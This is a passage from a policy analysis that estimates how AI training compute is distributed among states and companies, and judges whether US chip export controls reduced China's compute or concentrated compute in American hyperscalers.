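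The "sovereign" label also doesn't guarantee independence from foreign suppliers. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI that are marketed as giving customers more domestic control over infrastructure, data and models. It finds that these products often shift a country's dependence rather than end it. A government that moves its data from an American cloud to a local company with Nvidia chips gets a provider bound by its own laws, but it still needs Nvidia for the next generation of hardware.

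### Research, users and the number of states that pass

A developer with just enough chips for its final training run would have none left for experiments to decide what to train, or to run the finished model for users. OpenAI's figures give an idea of how many more chips it would need. Research and development used about half of OpenAI's compute, and Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of its research and development spending.

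- One run of 10^26 operations occupies 32,000 H100s for 90 days, the same as about 8,000 H100s for a year.
- If that is a tenth of research and development, the total is 80,000 H100s for a year.
- If serving users takes as much again, the developer needs 160,000 H100s.

This is five times the number for the training run alone, but still low compared with what leading developers use. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 1.19 million H100e in December 2025 and that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers, used 620,000. The leaders train more than one model a year and have many more users than a national project would need to serve at first. A state could manage with less if it only wanted a capable model for its own civil service, but it would need something closer to Anthropic's total to compete for customers and researchers.

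The number of states that reach each level depends on how the 5.9 million H100e outside the United States and China are divided. A rough calculation can spread them over the other 31 countries in the Oxford cloud census in two ways. In the more even version, the second-largest holder has half as much as the largest, the third has a third as much, and so on. In the more uneven version, the second has a quarter as much as the largest and the third has a ninth.

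| Standard | H100e needed | States that pass, more even | States that pass, more uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 10^26 operations in 90 days | 32,000 | 33 | 12 |
| One such run a year, plus research and users | 160,000 | 11 | 6 |
| One run of 10^27 operations in 90 days | 320,000 | 6 | 5 |
| Anthropic's use in December 2025 | 1.19 million | 3 | 3 |

The counts include the United States and China. In the uneven version, the third country would have 3.7 million H100e, slightly more than China's 3.3 million, so the real distribution is probably more even. The first row is the least certain because its count depends on which small countries fall just above or below the threshold. Whatever the exact distribution, about five or six states probably host enough compute for a run of 10^27 operations, and hardly any besides the United States and China host as much as Anthropic used a year ago.

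Hosting this much compute does not mean that anyone in the country can use it all for one project. Malaysia might host 320,000 H100e, but they are spread over a dozen cloud companies with contracts to serve customers elsewhere. Frontier compute has to be under one holder's control, and fewer states meet that condition. Even China's compute is scattered. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 is the world's largest site, so it must have at least as much as the 1.02 million H100e at Abilene, which puts Horinger at 70,000 or more. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs at most half of that 70,000, but a 90-day run of 10^27 needs more than four times as much as 70,000.

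Counting by the nationality of owners gives an even shorter list. CoreWeave was probably the sixth-largest owner in the world at the end of 2025, with 852,000 H100e, and the five above it were all American. If that ranking is right, no company outside the United States owned as much compute as Anthropic was using. A few probably owned more than 320,000 H100e, most likely in China. CoreWeave claims to be larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined, in which case at most two European neoclouds could have owned that many. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, which gives them more compute, but the host states and the chips' owners can influence how long they keep access to it.

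## Judging whether export controls left fewer states with frontier compute

American export controls have not pushed any state below the level of compute needed to train a frontier model. China probably has a fifth to a half less compute on its territory than it would have without them. The controls may also have kept China's largest companies from owning as much compute as a leading American developer uses.

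### The controls on China since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes the rules, began with a control that was easy to design around. From October 2022, a chip needed a license for China if it exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but roughly the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100. Chinese customers bought about 240,000 of them in a year, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

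The October 2023 rule made the limits on arithmetic speed much stricter, which stopped sales of both chips. It took effect on November 17, 2023 and kept the license requirement for all of China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. It also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Exporters later asked whether this part still applied, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed in May 2026 that it did. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a license to buy an advanced chip but generally not to rent one.

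BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, restricts such rentals. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad that will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the shipment.

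| Date | American rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | License for chips such as the A100 sold to China | In force, with the stricter limits of 2023 |
| October 2023 | License for the A800, H800 and similar chips, and for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad | In force |
| April 2025 | License for the H20 | The United States lifted the restriction in July 2025, but China then limited imports |
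| December 2025 | Approval in principle of H200 sales, with case-by-case licensing from January 2026 | The policy stands, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| November 2026 | License for data centers that serve Chinese companies, and for chips sent to five countries | In force since November 19 |

"Significant" compute means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which would need ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations. The rule counts linked data centers together, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by spreading customers over several sites.

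Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of social media companies. The rule could end most large rentals or leave many in place, depending on how many licenses BIS grants.

China's own import limits have also held back sales. The United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

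Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to October 25, about 2 percent of its data center revenue. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said Nvidia was no longer shipping them but gave no reason. At $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, so most of the chips in Hong Kong were not part of that quarter's sales. They may have come from the roughly 700,000 that Nvidia held in stock at the end of 2025.

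### China's compute by source

ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100e of compute around the end of 2025. That is 14 percent of the 20 million H100e that chip designers had sold worldwide.

| Source | H100e | 90% interval | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
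| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | 16% |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |

Legal imports are the best-known part of China's compute because the sellers are public companies. They include 1.5 million H20s, which make up three-quarters of the imported chips but less than half of their total computing power in H100 equivalents (H100e). This unit understates the H20's value for running models.

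Huawei made more than three-quarters of the domestic compute. Alibaba's chip business, T-Head, came second with about 70,000 H100e, followed by Cambricon with 44,000. The H100e figures rely on the makers' specifications, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always perform as specified.

Chips rented abroad are the largest source and the hardest to estimate. ChinaTalk estimated ranges for known clusters, then added an allowance for undiscovered ones. Most of the total comes from Southeast Asia, and the main uncertainty concerns a cluster that Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. Clusters used by Tencent and Alibaba add to the total. None of the large American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute served Chinese customers.

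Chinese limits on sending data abroad are a more plausible obstacle to large training runs on these chips than the distance to China, which ChinaTalk suggests makes them unsuitable. That suggestion seems wrong, because the heavy traffic during training is between chips in the same data center, and a developer in Beijing only needs to send data and instructions.

A second ChinaTalk author independently estimated the compute needed to train and serve Chinese models and also got about 2.8 million. Both methods involve so much guesswork that the agreement, though encouraging, could easily be luck.

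### Why the smuggling estimates differ

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e of compute were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines an estimate based on indictments and press investigations into chips that went missing outside China with another based on reports about sellers inside China.

The public allegations about missing chips add up to 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of that:

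- American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, equal to about 141,000 H100e. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth reached China.
- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 equal about 111,000 H100e, but nobody has shown publicly that they are all in China.

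Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, so Epoch AI discounts them. Its estimate then depends most on the assumption that investigators have detected about a quarter of all smuggling. The resulting median is 530,000 H100e smuggled to China, which implies that the known cases delivered roughly 130,000 after the discounts. If investigators had detected 80 percent of the smuggling, the total would be about 160,000, and if they had detected 10 percent, it would be 1.3 million.

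The estimate based on Chinese sellers is higher, at 700,000 chips. It multiplies the likely number of sellers by the likely number of chips each one sells. Its interval extends to 2.3 million because a few very large sellers could greatly raise the total.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | about 140,000 | about 103,000 |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
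| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

The CNAS figure is lowest because it covers only one year. ChinaTalk used it for 2024 and added its own estimate for 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is 23 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 47 percent higher in H100e, so about half of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips people smuggled. Epoch thinks Nvidia's powerful Blackwell chips made up about half of the total in 2025, while ChinaTalk assumes more of the older H100s. Reports that the B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most popular chip on the Chinese market support Epoch's view.

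These estimates also change quickly with new evidence. The Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

The highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, where Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about 1.0 million H100e if all were Hoppers, or 1.8 million if all were Blackwells.

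Part of the evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them first. The figures also include ordinary servers. But servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary ones.

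SemiAnalysis's estimate is closer to Epoch's than it looks, because it also covers most of 2026. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade that year, which would be 370,000 to 550,000 H100e at $20,000 to $30,000 each. Adding this to Epoch's 660,000 gives 1.0 to 1.2 million, within the range implied by 1.5 gigawatts. Both estimates may therefore be about right, although SemiAnalysis keeps much of its data private.

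Using Epoch's figure for smuggling and ChinaTalk's for the other sources, China had about 2.0 million H100e on its territory at the end of 2025, and its companies could use about 3.0 million. Smuggled chips and compute rented abroad made up more than half of that 3.0 million.

### Huawei's output and the Horinger site

Domestic production is the only source of compute that the United States cannot cut off by blocking chip shipments. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million from Nvidia. Huawei's main chip that year, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Huawei will therefore produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia.

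This ratio agrees with a rough calculation from total sales. Chip designers are on course to sell about 33 million H100e in 2026. Nvidia usually accounts for two-thirds of sales, which would be 22 million. Each Huawei chip counts as between 0.5 H100e (for an Ascend 950) and 0.76 (for the older 910C, which contains two processors), so Huawei's output is between 0.75 and 1.1 million H100e. Nvidia would then produce 19 to 29 times as much as Huawei.

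Huawei is behind mainly because of manufacturing. Its foundry, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC because American and allied controls keep the best lithography machines out of China. Huawei plans to compensate by making larger chips, connecting 8,192 of them in one system and, from 2030, stacking processors, which Nvidia reportedly plans to do in 2028. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

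Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the power capacity of this large Huawei site from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Four buildings can supply 286 megawatts to computers, and three of them appear to be running. They probably hold about 113,000 Huawei chips, or 81,000 H100e, with an interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

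Horinger has little compute for its power supply. If its four buildings are about equal, the three in use provide fewer than 400 H100e per megawatt, less than half as many as Stargate Abilene. China's abundant electricity can compensate for inefficient chips only if Huawei can make enough of them. A run of 10^27 operations would take about a year using the whole site. Only two other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye found are likely to be as large or slightly larger.

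### The gap between American and Chinese developers

Estimates of the gap between the United States and China are fairly close. Dan Wang's Freedom Frequency essay *America and China* gives the United States roughly seven times as much compute as China, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. Epoch AI's country shares of 72 and 10 percent also imply about seven to one. Counting what Chinese companies rent abroad narrows the gap. If they could use 3.0 million of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, everyone else had less than six times as much.

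The gap between individual developers can be larger than the gap between the two countries, because China's smaller total is divided among many companies. In December 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projected a tenfold gap between the leading American and Chinese developers. This is plausible. If OpenAI's compute tripled in 2026, as its spending did, it will end the year with about 5.2 million H100e. A tenth of that is 520,000, or a quarter of all the compute in China a year earlier, so a Chinese developer would need a large share of the country's compute to reach that.

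Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. Pooling China's 2.0 million H100e would have given a single Chinese project slightly more compute than OpenAI used at the end of 2025. But the project would have had to coordinate Huawei chips, H20s and smuggled Blackwells spread over many sites, and take them from companies that were using them to serve customers.

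### What China would have had without controls

China's earlier share of Nvidia's sales is the best starting point. In November 2023, Nvidia told investors that China and the other destinations affected by the new export controls had consistently provided about 20 to 25 percent of its data center revenue. Nvidia had supplied about two-thirds of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, or 13.3 million, and a fifth of that is 2.7 million.

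The table also assumes that without controls, Chinese companies would have bought half as many domestic chips (450,000 H100e) and rented half as much compute abroad (500,000 H100e). It keeps the world total fixed because TSMC had little spare capacity, so more chips for China would have meant fewer for others.

| China's share of Nvidia's sales | Compute in China | Compute that Chinese companies could use |
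|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.8 million H100e (19% of the world) | 4.3 million (21%) |
| 20% | 3.1 million (16%) | 3.6 million (18%) |
| 15% | 2.5 million (12%) | 3.0 million (15%) |
| **Estimate with controls** | **2.0 million (10%)** | **3.0 million (15%)** |

If China would have kept 20 to 25 percent of the world's AI compute without the controls, they reduced the compute on its territory by 35 to 47 percent. If it would have kept 15 percent, they reduced it by less than a fifth and didn't change how much compute Chinese companies could use, because the companies could rent the difference abroad.

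A constant 20 percent may be too high because American companies have increased their spending so much. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that limited capital, as well as export controls, holds back Chinese developers. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft's capital spending on AI was about $80 billion in 2025.

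But Chinese companies also spent almost $18 billion on H20s, a chip Nvidia had deliberately weakened, between early 2024 and April 2025. That was about 12 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue over the period. At $28,000 each, the same money would have bought 640,000 H100s, with almost three times the computing capacity of the H20s. Some customers may have been stockpiling because they expected a ban, but Chinese companies would probably have spent more if they could have bought Nvidia's best chips. A reasonable range is 15 to 20 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue.

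Without export controls, money would have limited China's chip purchases more in 2026 than in earlier years. Nvidia's data center revenue in the year to October was about $334 billion. To account for a fifth of that, Chinese buyers would have had to spend $67 billion, almost four times Alibaba's annual AI budget. China's share of new chips would probably have fallen anyway, though not to the 2 percent of revenue that came from licensed Hopper sales in the latest quarter.

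### Do the controls explain the gap?

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have substantially slowed China's progress, even though American officials were often months late in closing gaps in the rules. The A800 and H800, which were sold during one such delay, supplied a third of all the compute that China has imported legally. According to RAND, Chinese companies can still produce competitive models because controls affect the whole industry more than any single training run. A run of 10^26 operations needs 32,000 H100s for 90 days, which is less than 2 percent of the compute in China. A developer can get that many chips and still have too few for experiments and for serving users.

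The Wilson Center's *America's AI Strategy* takes the opposite view, arguing that China is getting around the barriers while developing cheaper, more efficient models and a strong position in open-source AI. The large role of smuggling and rental supports the first claim. Efficiency is a weaker argument, because American developers can copy published methods and use them with several times as many chips. Efficient models do help China where a rival's extra compute adds little, such as in simple products that have to be cheap.

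Critics also argue that the controls helped Huawei by giving it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The controls surely increased demand for Huawei's chips, and the revenue pays for research. But Huawei's output depends on how many good chips SMIC can make, and controls on manufacturing equipment limit that number. The criticism would become much stronger if China built its own advanced lithography machines, but Somala and Bye don't expect such machines to have much effect until after 2030.

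Supporters of selling chips to China say the sales would keep it dependent on American technology. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* rejects this, comparing it to arguments business leaders made decades ago, before the United States lost its lead in other industries. Better evidence against it is that China limited purchases of the H20 in 2025 and the H200 in 2026, both times after Washington had agreed to allow them. Sales can't create much dependence if the Chinese government won't let companies buy the chips in large numbers.

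China's purchasing policy therefore explains part of the present gap. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have increased the compute in China at the end of 2025 by 30 percent. They would also have filled more than half of China's shortfall of 1.1 million H100e, which assumes that China would otherwise have kept a fifth of Nvidia's sales. But it's hard to separate this policy from the controls. China's supply had been cut off in 2022, 2023 and 2025, so its government had good reason to accept a shortage to build up its own suppliers. If that was Beijing's main motive, the controls indirectly caused some of the later shortage.

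Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues for tighter controls and warns that China could come close to the frontier by 2028 without them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially from them. The paper's prediction also depends on whether Chinese companies can keep renting compute abroad. If BIS refused every license for large rentals and Chinese companies found no replacement, they would lose up to a third of the compute they could use at the end of 2025, a larger immediate loss than any earlier control caused.

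Chinese companies would still have some alternatives. The exemption for recommender systems helps ByteDance, whose main products depend on them. According to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies can also legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

### Why other states are short of compute

Licensing can explain a shortage of chips only in states that needed licenses, and most did not need them. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule would have extended licensing to the whole world, but the government never enforced it, and BIS has now formally withdrawn it.

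| States | License required | Main limit on compute through 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Japan, United Kingdom | No | Slow construction, power and limited investment |
| Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Since November 2023 | Licensing |
| Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil | Since November 2026, except for American companies | Money, power and local demand |
| Russia | Yes | Sanctions and money |
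| Most poorer states | Usually no | Money, power and demand |

The clearest evidence that something other than export licensing limits most states' compute comes from rich American allies. German companies could buy as many Nvidia chips as they could pay for, but Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found that new data centers in Germany take unusually long to build. Europe also has no company that spends on the scale of Google or Microsoft. Removing every export control would not have changed either problem.

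Hardware costs hold back poorer states long before licensing does. A cluster for a training run of 10^27 operations costs about $12 billion, including buildings, and its owner needs enough paying customers to keep it busy. Few states have a government or company that could take that risk.

The Gulf states are different because they have both money and cheap energy. Licensing is the most likely reason they had so little compute by 2025, although later agreements with Washington have made large projects possible. American policy toward them has had aims beyond keeping chips from reaching China. CNAS (2025) recommended working with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates on data centers while ensuring that they did not overtake the United States in compute. Without licensing, one or both countries might have reached 320,000 H100e sooner.

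The earlier controls probably increased the amount of compute in Malaysia. Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips rented them abroad instead, and many of the data centers they used were in Johor. If 400,000 of the roughly 1 million H100e they rented were in Malaysia, this demand alone would have given the country enough chips for a run of 10^27 operations, though foreign customers would have decided how to use them.

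The November 2026 rule threatens that business. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the rule would reduce demand for AI compute in existing and new data centers in Southeast Asia, with the largest effect in Malaysia, according to the South Korean news site iNews24. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. They also describe data center operators trying to sell their chips and banks suspending loans. American cloud companies can still import chips under the exemption, so Malaysia may keep much of its compute while American companies own more of it.

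### Did the number of states fall?

Whether export controls left fewer states with frontier compute depends on what a state must have to count as having it. The table compares the situation at the end of 2025 with a world without controls, using the levels of compute from the previous section.

| Standard | Effect of the controls on the number of states |
|---|---|
| Hosts 32,000 H100e, enough for a run of 10^26 operations | At most a small fall, with Russia the likeliest state to be missing |
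| Hosts 320,000 H100e, enough for a run of 10^27 | Little or no net change: they may have delayed a Gulf state and added Malaysia |
| Hosts 1.19 million H100e, as much as Anthropic used | No change for China, which passes in either case |
| Has a domestic company that owns 620,000 H100e, as much as SpaceXAI used | Probably a fall from two states to one |

Russia is a doubtful case even at the lowest level, because sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine would have made large purchases difficult without any rule on AI chips.

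The last row depends on how Chinese companies divide their country's compute. If the largest company owned a quarter of it, as Google does of the world's, that company had about 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025. If 20 percent of Nvidia's sales had gone to China, the company would have had about 780,000, more than SpaceXAI used. At 15 percent, it would have had slightly more than 600,000, just below the threshold. The controls probably kept China off this list, but a modest error in the assumed share of China's compute or of Nvidia's sales would reverse the result.

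More states can train a given model now than in 2022, despite the controls, because chips have become cheaper and far more numerous. But the leading developers' compute grows several-fold every year, so a delay of one or two years in getting chips can leave a state far behind them, even if it eventually receives every chip it ordered.

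## Judging whether export controls concentrate compute in American firms

Export controls on China probably account for three to five percentage points of the five hyperscalers' 71 percent share of the world's AI compute. They explain little or none of the hyperscalers' share of compute outside China, where custom chips and money matter more. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 would have favored large American cloud companies much more openly, but the government withdrew it before anyone had to comply.

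### How a control can favor American owners

When chips are scarce and an export control removes some buyers, the remaining buyers get the chips. Most of those buyers are American, but not all are hyperscalers. If CoreWeave buys chips that would have gone to Alibaba, American companies own more compute, but the share held by the top five companies stays the same.

License terms can also favor large companies. Officials can check a few large cloud companies more easily than hundreds of small ones, and the cost of complying doesn't rise in proportion to the number of chips. If audits, guards and lawyers cost $5 million a year at each site, that yearly cost equals 18 percent of the price of the chips at a site with 1,000 H100s, but less than 0.2 percent at a site with 100,000.

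Controls also lead foreign companies to rent chips they would otherwise have bought, as ByteDance does from Oracle in Malaysia. The estimate of China's compute without controls assumed that controls had added about 500,000 H100e to the compute Chinese companies rent abroad. If the top five own half of that, this extra renting has added at most about one percentage point to their share.

### The AI Diffusion rule

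The AI Diffusion rule would have required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the buyer's country. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) converts the rule's limits into H100 equivalents.

| Destination | Limit for companies without special approval |
|---|---|
| United States and 18 allies | None, if the buyer's headquarters are also in one of these countries |
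| About 140 other countries, including India, Malaysia, Brazil and Saudi Arabia | 49,901 H100e per country through 2027, or twice that if the government signed an agreement with Washington |
| 23 countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau | Sales effectively banned |

A customer in a middle-group country could also buy up to 1,699 H100e a year without a license, and these purchases didn't count toward the country's limit. The limit therefore had little effect on the smallest buyers. It mattered to mid-sized local clouds, since one cluster of 20,000 GB200 chips, costing around $1 billion, would have used up the country's allowance.

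Large cloud companies could avoid the country limits by applying for a status called Universal Validated End User, which was open to companies from the United States and the 18 allies. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips sent to companies with this status would not count against a country's allowance. BIS required these companies to place no more than 25 percent of their AI compute outside the allied group and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States.

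Under a percentage limit, the company with the most chips gets the largest allowance. The table applies the 7 percent limit to the chips companies owned at the end of 2025.

| Buyer | H100e allowed in one middle-group country |
|---|---|
| Google | 349,000 |
| Microsoft | 245,000 |
| Amazon | 175,000 |
| Oracle | 70,000 |
| CoreWeave | 60,000 |
| All companies without approval, combined | 49,901 |

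With approval, Google alone could have placed seven times as much compute in Malaysia as all companies without approval combined. Google's limit would also have risen as it bought more chips at home, while Malaysia's allowance for those other companies was fixed through 2027.

Local companies could apply for a national version of the status, which allowed up to about 320,000 H100e in one country. That is nearly as much as Google's limit and enough for a 90-day training run of 10^27 operations. But the limit rose to that level only gradually, and companies from the middle group could apply only if their government had an arrangement with the US government. Approved companies also needed permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the allied countries. Under the rule, a local company could have become a large cloud provider but would have struggled to become a frontier developer.

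Patel and colleagues called the rule regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, meaning that it served the companies it was supposed to regulate. The limits support the claim that these companies would have gained from the rule, but don't prove that they influenced it. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, complained that the government had not consulted the industry at all.

Oracle does not fit well with the view that the rule favored American incumbents. Patel and colleagues found that Oracle's planned data centers abroad far exceeded the limits, and that Microsoft's plans in Malaysia would have brought it to the 7 percent per-country limit. Glueck (2025), in *America Last?*, pointed out that a company placing 7 percent of its compute in each country would reach the 25 percent limit after three and a half countries. If Google had taken one percentage point of the world's compute from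 Oracle because of these limits, the top-five share would not have changed, but the HHI would have risen by about 40 points.

Glueck also objected to the security requirements. Approved data centers needed a yearly outside audit, windowless server rooms, and either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Companies had to report their chips to the government twice a year. These requirements would have been a small burden for Oracle and a much larger one for a cloud company with one site.

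The rule could have raised the top-five share by only about four percentage points, even if it had moved all of the middle group's expected AI capacity to those firms. In January 2025 Patel and colleagues expected AI chips to account for more than 5 gigawatts of data center capacity in the middle group by 2027. With Blackwell chips, that would be about 6 million H100e, or 4 percent of the projected world total at the end of 2027. The real effect would have been smaller, because American clouds already planned to own part of that capacity.

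Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, BIS told officials not to enforce it, according to *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). But the rule remained in the regulations, as the Commerce Department confirmed to the GAO, Congress's auditor, in a case decided in May 2026. An adviser to mostly smaller companies said in June 2025 that she would not feel comfortable telling a client to ignore the rule entirely, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). Some small companies may therefore have paid for legal advice about an unenforced rule, but that can hardly have affected who owns the world's chips.

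### The preference now in force

BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion rule in November 2026. The same document introduced the license requirement for chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries, which exempts American companies. This preference for American companies covers far fewer countries than the Diffusion rule's did, but it is stronger in those five because American companies face no 7 percent limit and companies from allied countries no longer get the same treatment as American ones.

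The exemption depends on a company's nationality rather than its size, so it helps a small American neocloud as much as it helps Microsoft. It should increase American ownership in the five countries, but its effect on the top five's share of that ownership is uncertain. According to Nanos and colleagues, Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they cannot ship servers already on order. Some of these servers may go to American companies operating in the same countries.

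Another part of the rule favors established chip designers. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are subject to the controls, and according to Morrison Foerster, the rule leaves factories fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer lacks approved or authorized status. Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, so its terms may still change.

### The Gulf deals

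The American government has had a say in who buys advanced chips in the Gulf since 2023, when it began requiring licenses to export them there. The Biden administration supported a 2024 partnership between Microsoft and G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*.

The plans grew much larger in 2025. Reuters reported in May that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centers in the country. If all the chips were Blackwells, American companies would receive up to 1 million H100e a year and G42 up to 250,000.

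The first large approvals for local companies came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorized up to 35,000 GB300 chips (about 88,000 H100e) each for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. G42's authorization was roughly a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the reported plan. Neither authorization proves that the chips arrived.

Whether such a deal concentrates compute depends on what would have happened without it. If G42 would have bought all 500,000 chips in a free market, the reported split moves 1 million H100e a year to American owners, or 3 percent of the chips sold worldwide in 2026. If the US government would have refused the licenses, the deal gives a local company compute that it could not have had. Refused licenses are the more realistic comparison for judging the deals themselves, and a free market is more realistic for judging the whole licensing policy.

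### Proposals to serve American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China and other "countries of concern". To get an export license, a chipmaker would have had to certify that it had done so and had no backlog of American orders, according to Mondaq. The Act would also have barred it from offering foreign buyers better prices.

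The Senate passed the proposal in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, but the House version left it out. Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had urged senators to drop it. In December, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025) reported that the final bill was not expected to include the proposal, and it did not.

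Supporters of the GAIN AI Act argued that American companies should not have to wait behind Chinese ones for scarce chips. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes the act as less than an export ban, because chipmakers could still sell whatever Americans didn't want. In a severe shortage, the act would differ little from a ban, because a chipmaker whose American customers always have unfilled orders can never certify that it has no backlog.

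Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* makes a different objection. Foreign customers would know that an American company could take over their purchase at the last moment, so they would have less reason to negotiate and would probably offer less. This could push Chinese buyers toward Huawei even when American buyers didn't want the chips.

The act would have given every American buyer the same right, but a university or start-up would still have needed the money to use it. The amount at stake is also small now, since licensed Hopper sales to China were about 2 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the latest quarter. If the top five had bought 60 percent of those chips, their share of Nvidia's sales would have risen by little more than one percentage point.

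### The top-five share without controls on China

China had about 5 percent of the world's owned compute at the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled chips. Suppose that it would have had 20 percent without the controls, and that every other owner's share would have shrunk in proportion. The top-five share would then have been

71% × (80 ÷ 95) ≈ 60%

The five companies hold about 75 percent of the compute outside China (71 ÷ 95). Without the controls, they would also have held 75 percent (60 ÷ 80). The calculation assumes that the displaced chips went to owners outside China in proportion to their shares, so the controls can't change the five companies' share there.

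That assumption is probably wrong, because China would have bought Nvidia chips, and the top five's share of Nvidia purchases is smaller than their share of all compute. The table keeps China at 20 percent and varies the share of the displaced chips that went to the top five.

| Share of displaced chips that went to the top five | Top-five share without controls, worldwide | Same, outside China |
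|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56% | 70% |
| 75% (in proportion to all compute) | 60% | 75% |
| 60% (in proportion to Nvidia purchases) | 62% | 78% |
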